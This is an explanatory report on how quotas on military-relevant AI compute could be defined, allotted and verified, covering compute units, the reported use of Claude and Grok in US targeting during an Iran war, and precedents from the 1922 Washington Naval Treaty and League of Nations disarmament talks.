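# Quotas on military-relevant AI compute: how they could be allotted and verified

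## What is an AI compute quota, and why would anyone limit compute?

An AI compute quota is a limit on how much computing power, or "compute", a state or company may hold or use for artificial intelligence. The idea comes from arms control. Governments would agree on a limit for each party, as the naval powers agreed on warship tonnages between the world wars, and then check one another's holdings. Specialists measure compute in chips, speed or total operations.

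No such agreement is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, places international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six US AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in the accord legally compels the signers to change what they do.

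People favour limits for different reasons. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could keep the ability to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, if they came to think its further development unacceptably dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* focuses more on rivalry between states. Major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and the board thinks that trusted ways of checking claims about AI could lower the risk of an arms race. US officials have had a narrower military concern since they began restricting chip exports to China in 2022. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they fear that models trained on advanced chips could be used in unmanned combat systems, target recognition and missile guidance. The public is also uneasy about AI, partly because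 of jobs. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

The same rivalry makes a deal harder to reach. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because, he said, America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If Salib is right, how the total compute is divided between the two countries matters as much as how large it is.

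### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI model performs vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations, most of which can run at the same time. AI chips, also called GPUs or accelerators, are built for this parallel work and far outperform ordinary processors at it, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. The best known is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Operators connect thousands of these chips in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

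Training produces a model. Chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its performance improves, which takes tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but a popular model runs in many copies at once. They collected industry estimates from 2019–2021 that put inference at 60% to 90% of machine-learning computing. Developers also use compute for research, which Epoch AI, a research group, lists separately from training and inference in its *AI Chip Users* estimates. All this work runs on the same kinds of chip, so a count of chips alone does not show what they are used for.

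### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware. Speed multiplied by running time gives total FLOP.

FLOP/s figures are very large, so researchers often convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold worldwide totaled more than 15 million H100e as of January 2026.

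US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, roughly in proportion, so TPP is about the same at any bit length. Where it differs, the rules use the highest value. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note, lists the same TPP for the H200, a later chip with the same peak speed.

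One threshold in current law can be expressed in all these units. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

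| Unit | The same quantity | Working |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,000,000 | the figure in the rule |
| H100e | about 760 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 |
| FLOP/s (8-bit, peak) | 1.5 × 10^18 | 12,000,000 trillion ÷ 8 |
| Total FLOP in 30 days | about 1.6 × 10^24 | peak speed × 2.6 million seconds × 40% |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750 chips. The total in the last row is the least certain because it depends on the chips averaging 40% of their peak speed over the month. It would also be half as large if the developer trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

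All of these units are based on paper specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. This lets manufacturers design around a limit. The US controls of October 2022 set a threshold for the speed of connections between chips, and Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed under it. Officials concluded that these chips could train models nearly as well as the banned ones, and a year after setting the threshold they dropped it and rewrote the criteria. A treaty that counted only TPP would encourage manufacturers to design around it in the same way.

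A quota also needs a rule for deciding which country a chip counts against. A few very large technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, and American companies often build data centres abroad. If a US firm owns an H100 in Malaysia and a Chinese customer uses it, the chip could count against any of the three countries. The November 2026 rule is based on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data centre is. A treaty based on the data centre's location would give quite different totals.

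### Four things a limit can bind

The most direct target is the size of a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP. This rule limits the compute used to train any one model, but not how many models a country trains or how many copies it runs afterwards. At 40% of peak speed, the world's chips as of January 2026 could together perform 10^24 FLOP about every minute and a half.

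A cap on the stock of chips instead limits the total computing capacity a state can hold. If a treaty allowed a state 1 million H100e, its training, research and inference would all have to fit within that capacity. This cap is the broadest of the limits, but it doesn't rule out any particular run, because a small stock can do a large job given enough time. The 760 H100e in the table would take a little over six months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

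Negotiators could instead limit the supply of new chips, for example each year. The United States already does something similar unilaterally, though without a yearly figure. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review of a licence to sell chips such as the H200 to China must certify that total shipments of that product there will not exceed half of those to US customers. The limit applies to each product separately and does not cover the chips that Huawei designs in China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight international proposals, two of which would cap production itself. A supply limit would soon restrict the total stock of chips, which has grown so fast that Epoch AI estimates most of it was shipped in the last two years, but it would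 leave whoever bought early with a lead.

The remaining possibility is to limit the share of compute that a party spends on one activity. A state might, for example, keep all its chips but agree to use no more than a tenth of them for training new models. Hospitals and businesses could go on using existing models, which should make the limit easier to accept. But it is hard to separate training models from running them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes training methods that rely heavily on inference, the computation used to run a model, such as having models generate training data or play against themselves.

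### Quotas, ceilings and reporting thresholds

A quota applies to a particular party. If the United States gets one figure and China another, negotiators have to choose a formula for setting those figures, and usually a baseline date for measuring existing holdings. The 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty avoids these choices because it is the same for everyone. It does not make the parties equal, however, since a state with ten times as many chips as its neighbour could still carry out ten times as many permitted runs.

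Much of the law that mentions compute does not limit it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's ceiling, but companies may train models as far above it as they like. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", and the company behind it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Erben and colleagues recommend using such thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, so the threshold has to rise as the industry grows. In April 2026 tens of models were on course to pass the EU's threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

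The 12 million TPP in the American rule is a threshold too, but a stricter one, because exceeding it requires permission. The United States has also written actual quotas for countries. A January 2025 rule capped the total processing power that exporters could send to each of many countries in a given period, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The United States set those quotas alone, never enforced them, and formally rescinded them in November 2026.

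### Why compute is the thing to limit

An AI model has three technical inputs: compute, data and algorithms. The model learns from data, and algorithms determine what the chips do with that data. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for governing compute rather than the other two, starting with its importance. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing some 350-million-fold in 13 years. Over that period, more compute reliably improved performance, and the pattern was regular enough for researchers to plot as a curve. The curve predicts a model's general error rate better than its skill at any given task.

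Large amounts of compute also require physical installations that are hard to hide, although a determined state could put some underground or inside other industrial sites. By the authors' estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A large data centre can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a grid connection. The worldwide stock of AI compute in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

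The strongest reason to base quotas on compute may be that its supply chain depends on a few companies. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. An inspectorate could therefore monitor new chips at a handful of sites if the host governments consented, but this would not cover chips already sold.

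Data and algorithms cannot be controlled the way chips can. A chip that one person is using is not available to anyone else, and its owner can cut off a user by disconnecting it. A dataset or a published method can be copied easily, and withdrawing the original does not withdraw the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Good ideas also have no obvious unit of measurement. Inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about as much data and compute as earlier work. Researchers' talent is even harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly restrict how a government can control it.

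Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms steadily get more out of the same chips, so a fixed limit constrains capability less over time. Sastry and colleagues also accept that some dangerous systems, such as specialised AI for military use, need little compute. A cap high enough to spare ordinary businesses could miss such systems.

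## Can military compute be separated from civilian compute?

A quota on military compute would need a definition of military compute, which is hard to write. Armed forces run versions of commercial AI models, which companies train on the same chips they use for everything else. A trained model is a file, so a company can copy it onto a military network. Some weapons also carry their own small chips, far from any data centre.

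The most prominent recent case is the Maven Smart System, software that US forces used to help choose targets in the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir, a data-analysis company, built Maven for the Pentagon. The system combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence to help commanders find and rank targets. More than 20,000 military personnel were using it by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Maven includes Claude, the general-purpose model that Anthropic also sells to businesses and the public.

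Most of what the public knows about Claude's part in the strikes on Iran comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises their account, in which Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates, ranked the targets by importance and assessed the strikes afterwards. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Hours before the bombing began, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, because the company would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war.

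In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a federal court under oath that Maven also used a second commercial model, a version of Grok from Elon Musk's xAI. He credited the system with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in four days. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok, so it is unclear what each model did. Stanley was supporting the government's attempt to have a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres dismissed, which gave him a reason to stress how much the military needs those data centres.

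On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites media reports in which US officials confirmed American involvement. The reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

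Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought the military had followed this principle. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. If a developer cannot find out how a military customer used its model, a foreign inspector trying to measure "military use" would have even less information.

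### How much compute does a military need?

Running a model like this for a military may take few chips. Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word.) As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter, or internal number, that it uses. If the model is very large and uses a trillion parameters, a day's work comes to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 230 H100s could do at a tenth of their peak speed.

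This rough calculation leaves out other networks and surges in demand, so the real number could be several times higher. But the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was more than 60,000 times as large.

Training the model takes far more compute than running it, and happens in commercial data centres. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* quotes Stanley telling the court that the military "relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. According to The Decoder, he described Grok as one of just four models that support critical operations on the Secret and Top-Secret networks. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that he also called xAI's ability to run data centres at massive scale "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production". Negotiators who took that comparison literally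 would have to count the data centres behind a consumer chatbot as part of the US arsenal, but if they counted only the chips that run the military's copy, they might find a few hundred.

Chips inside weapons are a separate problem because inspectors would struggle to identify them. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and that its owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. On Line Opinion's *Grok AI and the new era of AI-enabled warfare*, a commentary piece, describes AI that helps attack drones navigate through jamming and recognise objects. A drone's computer has to be small and light, so even a large fleet might add little to a national compute total. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that if governments feared swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all such drones,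 with or without AI. Limiting the drones rather than the compute may well be the better approach for weapons of this kind.

### Three places to draw the line

A treaty could count only the compute that armed forces own, all compute at sites above a certain size, or only training that could yield military capability. The table applies each rule to four kinds of hardware, using an illustrative size limit of 1,000 H100e per site.

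| Hardware | Owned by armed forces | Above 1,000 H100e | Training with military potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 H100s running a copied model for an army | Counted if the army owns them | Not counted | Not counted |
| Commercial data centre training a general-purpose model | Not counted | Counted | Counted on a broad reading |
| Large data centre running a consumer chatbot | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
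| Chip in an attack drone | Counted, but hard to find | Not counted | Not counted |

A quota that counted only compute owned by armed forces would burden civilians least, because hospitals, universities and businesses could buy as many chips as they liked. It would also be the easiest to evade, because a government near its limit could rent compute from a company or have a contractor own the machines. The Pentagon already depends on private companies to train its most capable models, so the quota would leave out most of the compute used to train them.

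A size limit would apply whatever the chips were used for. Lamberth and Scharre find restrictions on large-scale compute attractive because they would work even if some chips were smuggled, since training a frontier model takes a great many chips and a few extra don't help much. But a size limit would also burden civilians. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues estimate in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026) that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. The great majority presumably do civilian work, but all those in large data centres would count towards the limit. The limit would still miss the army's 230 chips, and lowering it enough to include them would also cover many ordinary companies.

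The third rule would apply only to training, which Lamberth and Scharre consider the most effective point of control, and would leave businesses free to use existing models. But it is hard to decide which training "could yield military capability". Lamberth and Scharre call highly capable general-purpose models "inherently dual use", since the abilities that make them useful also help with tasks such as cyberattacks. Pruet and colleagues add that general systems are increasingly replacing specialised ones. The rule therefore covers every frontier training run if it is read broadly. If it covered only training with a declared military purpose, it would leave out the original training of commercial models such as Claude and Grok.

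A rule based on purpose has one encouraging precedent, an international protocol that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The protocol doesn't limit the power of lasers, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. But blinding people is a single function that a weapon's designers either intend or don't, while the developer of a general-purpose model may have no military function in mind. To show that a training run was harmless, the developer might have to open its data and plans to inspectors, who could learn commercial secrets from them.

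A rule about training also would not cover models that already exist. LLaMA leaked onto the internet despite Meta's attempts to limit access, and developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E within 14 and 15 months, respectively. An army could adapt such a model with a little extra training, without repeating the expensive initial training.

Of the three, only the size limit can be applied without knowing who will use the compute or why. A workable quota on "military-relevant" compute would therefore cover large-scale compute in general, most of which is civilian.

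### Is AI the wrong kind of thing to count?

Some critics would say that this proves arms control is the wrong tool. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and a treaty can cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the industrial base behind it: compute, chip factories, talent and energy. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector who checked the inventory before and after would find no change. (Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, as the authors disclose.)

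They are right about uses, but their claim that the inputs cannot be inspected or capped is harder to reconcile with their own proposal. They want the United States and its allies to deny China hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild", and they call hardware the most visible of the inputs. Officials would have to know where the chips are to enforce such controls, and a quota would require much the same information.

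Lamberth and Scharre argued in 2023 that because chips are a physical resource, governments can control access to them even when they cannot see what the software does. Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles. Several treaties limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because the other side could observe a missile more easily than its payload. Both sides gave up some conventional weapons to get a limit they could check. A compute quota would require a much larger sacrifice of the same kind, because it would also restrict civilian computing, whereas missiles had few civilian uses.

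Dodge and Hochberg's political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They also note that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. An accurate count of chips could expose cheating, but it could not make other governments respond. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states resist giving up weapons of high military value. If other governments come to see data centres as Stanley does, they will be reluctant to accept a cap.

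### Limits on use

Governments can also restrict what their armed forces do with compute without limiting how much they have. Trump and Xi Jinping apparently chose this course when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

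VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government has published a means of checking compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. They also have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

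The Iran war suggests that such a rule might change little. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said in March that people make the final decisions on strikes, according to Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране*. If so, the whole campaign would have complied. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each decision took, because many officers could have reviewed targets at once and planners had prepared some in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

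Lamberth and Scharre think rules about behaviour can work where other states can see it, for example in how autonomous ships act near other vessels. By contrast, they say, an adversary probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command. Human approval of targets is just as hard to see because it happens inside a command centre, and outsiders could not easily tell a careful review from a perfunctory one. The United States attaches a ban on military use to sales of H200 chips to China, but that ban is also hard to verify because a buyer could break it without moving the chips.

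One political advantage of a limit on use is that neither side has to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he still agreed that month to set up a channel with China for handling AI incidents. Bessent said the November understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That probably made it easier to reach. A quota would directly affect that competition, because it would fix how much compute each side could have.

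## How did earlier arms agreements divide limits among states?

A compute quota would need a figure for each country that its rivals would accept. Governments have divided limits before, on warships, soldiers and tanks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 started from each power's existing fleet. The League of Nations then spent about ten years looking for a formula to set army sizes based on population, geography and industry, but never found one. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact accepted equal ceilings, although their forces were far from equal.

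### The Washington ratio

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. After the First World War, the three countries with the largest navies faced a shipbuilding race that none of them wanted to pay for. Britain had just spent heavily on the war, and Japan lacked the resources to compete for long. The United States could have outbuilt both, but Americans of nearly every political persuasion thought the expense wasteful. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concludes that economic self-interest contributed at least as much to naval limits as the desire for peace did.

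The main limits covered capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty's text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, with a few exceptions. The treaty also set a total tonnage for each navy, which would apply as new ships replaced old ones.

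| Thousand tons | Capital ships kept | Capital ship limit | Ratio | Carrier limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 526 | 525 | 5 | 135 | 5 |
| British Empire | 559 | 525 | 5 | 135 | 5 |
| Japan | 301 | 315 | 3 | 81 | 3 |
| France | 218 | 175 | 1.7 | 60 | 2.2 |
| Italy | 180 | 175 | 1.7 | 60 | 2.2 |

(The first column includes the new ships that the United States and Britain could add, and converts the French and Italian figures from metric tons.)

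No formula produced these numbers. The limits for the three largest navies stayed close to the tonnage each was keeping, so nobody had to argue about what each country deserved. A formula that set tonnage in proportion to economic output would have given Japan about 95,000 tons instead of 315,000. Japan's economy was only 18% as large as America's at the start of the talks, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

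France did worse, because it had to accept the same limit as Italy although it was keeping about a fifth more tonnage. Colonel Requin, who later represented France at the League, complained that his government had let others impose terms on it because it did not know what it wanted (quoted in Chirouf, 1988, *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930*).

Aircraft carriers were so new that there were hardly any carrier fleets to measure. The treaty classed every existing carrier as "experimental" and let its owner replace it at any age. The three largest navies kept their 5:5:3 ratio, but France and Italy got a noticeably larger share than they had in capital ships.

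The powers also needed a common unit, and they chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and supplies aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Navies that had to cross an ocean could therefore carry more fuel without using up their limits. But the unit applied only to new ships. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own governments had assigned them, so the baseline mixed several national systems of measurement.

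### Ships that were almost finished

The American plan was to stop building ships at once and preserve the existing ranking of navies, which left open how to measure their existing strength. American officials counted ships under construction according to how much work had been done, and put Japan at about 60% of US strength. Japanese naval officers wanted 70%.

The delegations argued hardest over the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons. The Americans treated it as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it, while Japan insisted it was complete. The ship's tonnage equalled nearly 7% of the total tonnage on the American list, or about two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 70%.

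Under the compromise described by Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship. In return, the United States completed two battleships that were more than 90% finished. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it was allowed to build two new ones. The United States and Britain both scrapped older ships to make room for these.

The powers therefore approved about 135,000 tons of other new battleships to save one disputed ship. Britain's total still fell by 21,500 tons because it scrapped four ships in exchange for its two new ones, but the American total rose by about 25,000 tons. Negotiators setting a baseline for compute would face the same problem with half-built data centres, and a government that expected a treaty would have good reason to speed up construction.

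### Why Japan accepted less

Japan's delegates disagreed about what American industrial power meant for Japan. The president of Japan's Naval Staff College believed that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare as fully as it could, because the Americans could build ships indefinitely. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, saw that limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to reduce their fleet too. Without a treaty, Japan might have ended up with far fewer than three ships for every five American ones.

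As the other inducement, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, or to expand the repair yards and coastal defences already there. The American freeze covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Japan's covered Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups. Britain's covered Hong Kong and British islands east of longitude 110°, which left Britain free to fortify Singapore, farther west.

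A fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards near where it fights. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would have had to cross most of the Pacific and rely on the limited facilities in the Philippines and Guam, while Japan's ships would have been close to home. The freeze therefore made a Japanese fleet with three-fifths of the American tonnage considerably stronger in Japanese waters than the ratio suggests, and Japan could get this advantage without the United States conceding any tonnage.

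### Cruisers, and the end of the treaty

The treaty limited total tonnage only for capital ships and carriers. Navies could build any number of other warships, as long as each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less were also exempt from the total. The powers soon continued to compete by building cruisers close to both limits.

The 1927 Geneva naval conference broke down mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, American naval officers overlooked that Britain wanted more cruisers partly because France was building many submarines, which threatened British shipping. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had not limited the number of cruisers or submarines.

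The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to these smaller warships. It also barred countries from building replacement capital ships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). By 1930, the British and Americans had accepted that they needed different fleets, with more small ships for Britain and larger ships and guns for the United States. But after the Washington treaty, France did not ratify another mutual arms limit between the wars.

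By December 1934 Japan was demanding equality with Britain and the United States, and that month it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, so it expired on 31 December 1936. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, Japan decided to leave because it increasingly wanted an empire and its leaders thought, "probably correctly", that naval limits would hinder this. The leaders won over the public by pointing to Western racism and the threat of American domination in the western Pacific.

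The Americans had little to bargain with. They had let their fleet fall below its treaty limits, and the public opposed rearmament so firmly that President Roosevelt could not credibly threaten a new building race. The threat of such a race had helped persuade Japan to accept a lower limit than the United States in 1922. The treaty provided for a conference to reconsider the limits after eight years, but any change needed the consent of every party, including those whose relative position would suffer.

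### Lord Esher's units of 30,000 men

The League of Nations was responsible for limiting armies, which the Washington treaty did not cover. Article 8 of the League's Covenant committed members to reduce armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". It required the League's Council to plan the reductions with each state's geographical situation and circumstances in mind, but did not specify which circumstances mattered or how much.

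In 1922 Lord Esher, a British member of the League's expert commission on armaments, proposed dividing Europe's armies into units of 30,000 men and assigning each country a number of units without such calculations. France would get six, Italy and Poland four each, Britain three, Belgium two and Portugal one. A New Zealand newspaper's list from July 1922, preserved by Papers Past, gives sixteen countries a total of 47 units, or 1.41 million soldiers. The scheme excluded Germany because the peace treaty had already limited its army to 100,000.

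Headway (1922), the magazine of Britain's League of Nations Union, praised Esher's plan for using a "purely arbitrary ratio". Esher had copied the method used at Washington and avoided calculations of area, population and vulnerability, "about which it is possible to argue indefinitely". His plan covered only regular soldiers stationed at home in peacetime, not reserves, colonial garrisons or weapons.

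But Esher followed the Washington method only in part. The naval powers had started from their existing fleets, while his figures would have required very unequal sacrifices. Britain's limit of 90,000 men was almost the size of army that a government economy committee had already recommended. France's limit of 180,000 was well under half of the 475,000 men that its government was proposing to raise.

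People objected to the ranking even in Britain. Papers Past's *Army Reduction*, a report from London that July, describes astonishment that the British army would be smaller than those of Poland, Italy and Greece, and no larger than Romania's. The prime minister told Parliament that Esher did not speak for the government, according to Hansard (1922), the official record of debates.

The Grey River Argus' *Disarmament* (1922) reports a more technical objection from the League's commission, which thought that a count of soldiers was a poor guide to an army's strength unless it also covered weapons. The commission then set the scheme aside. According to an account in the Distant Reader library, Lord Robert Cecil, who presented the commission's report, suggested limiting soldiers by number and weapons by budget, and considering colonial forces separately.

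### The search for a formula

In December 1925 the League's Council created a Preparatory Commission to prepare for a general disarmament conference, and invited the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union to join. In its invitation to Washington (forwarded in Winslow (1925), *The Chargé in Switzerland (Winslow) to the Secretary of State*), the Council asked on what principles a "scale of armaments" might be drawn up. It suggested population, resources, geographical situation, communications, vulnerable frontiers, the time a country needed to mobilise and its degree of security. Seven years later, at the conference, China proposed a similar list of six factors, according to a League table of proposals in the National Library of Scotland.

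Neither list had any weights, and the weights decide the result. Suppose that two states must divide 500,000 soldiers. State A has 60% of their combined population but only 30% of the frontier that needs defending, and State B has the rest. If *p* is the weight given to population and 1 − *p* the weight given to frontiers, then:

State A's quota = 500,000 × (0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

| Weight on population | Weight on frontiers | State A | State B |
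|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 270,000 | 230,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 225,000 | 275,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 180,000 | 320,000 |

Both governments can do this calculation before the talks begin. A will argue that population matters most and B will argue for frontiers, so a debate about principles turns into a debate about army sizes. No neutral measurement could settle it, because nobody can observe how many soldiers a kilometre of frontier is worth. Adding more factors makes agreement harder, since each one gives some government another weight to dispute.

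The experts could not agree on what to measure. Cecil, Britain's delegate to the commission, told the House of Lords in 1926 that navies were simple to compare because one could count the ships and guns, but that armies had more varied equipment and troops of very different quality (Hansard). Time magazine made fun of the attempt to define armaments, reporting that French experts wanted to include birth rates and farm machinery, while the Dutch suggested fog and pigs.

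Lord Parmoor, who opened the same debate, said the experts had already found a number that was supposed to be enough for Germany's security, and asked why they could not do the same for other countries. Cecil replied that the commission had not yet discussed this. Germany's case was different because the victors had imposed its number. Five Central American republics did agree on ceilings for their armies in 1923, ranging from 2,000 men for Costa Rica to 5,200 for Guatemala, but they were small neighbours with forces of similar size.

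### War potential

France contributed to the debate the idea of "war potential", meaning the strength a country could eventually bring to a war, as distinct from the forces it had ready. Chirouf reproduces a definition that France's Supreme Council of National Defence gave its delegates in 1926. The definition covered people of all ages, material and financial resources, geography, and "intellectual resources" such as education, tradition and national mentality.

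The French did not propose to limit most of these things. They accepted that no treaty could cap a country's population or natural resources, although they did want controls on aircraft and chemical factories, which a government could quickly convert to making weapons. They mainly wanted to change how their strength was compared with Germany's. On paper, Germany was disarmed and France had the largest army in western Europe. But Germany had more people and much more heavy industry, so the French argued that they needed a larger standing army to be safe.

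A formula usually gives a more populous country a higher limit. A scale like China's would do so because such a country has more people to protect, but the French argument would lower its limit because it can raise more troops later. In the example above, dividing soldiers in proportion to population gives State A 300,000 and State B 200,000, and dividing them in inverse proportion swaps the two figures. The delegates therefore disagreed about whether some factors should raise or lower a country's limit, and no compromise between weights could resolve that.

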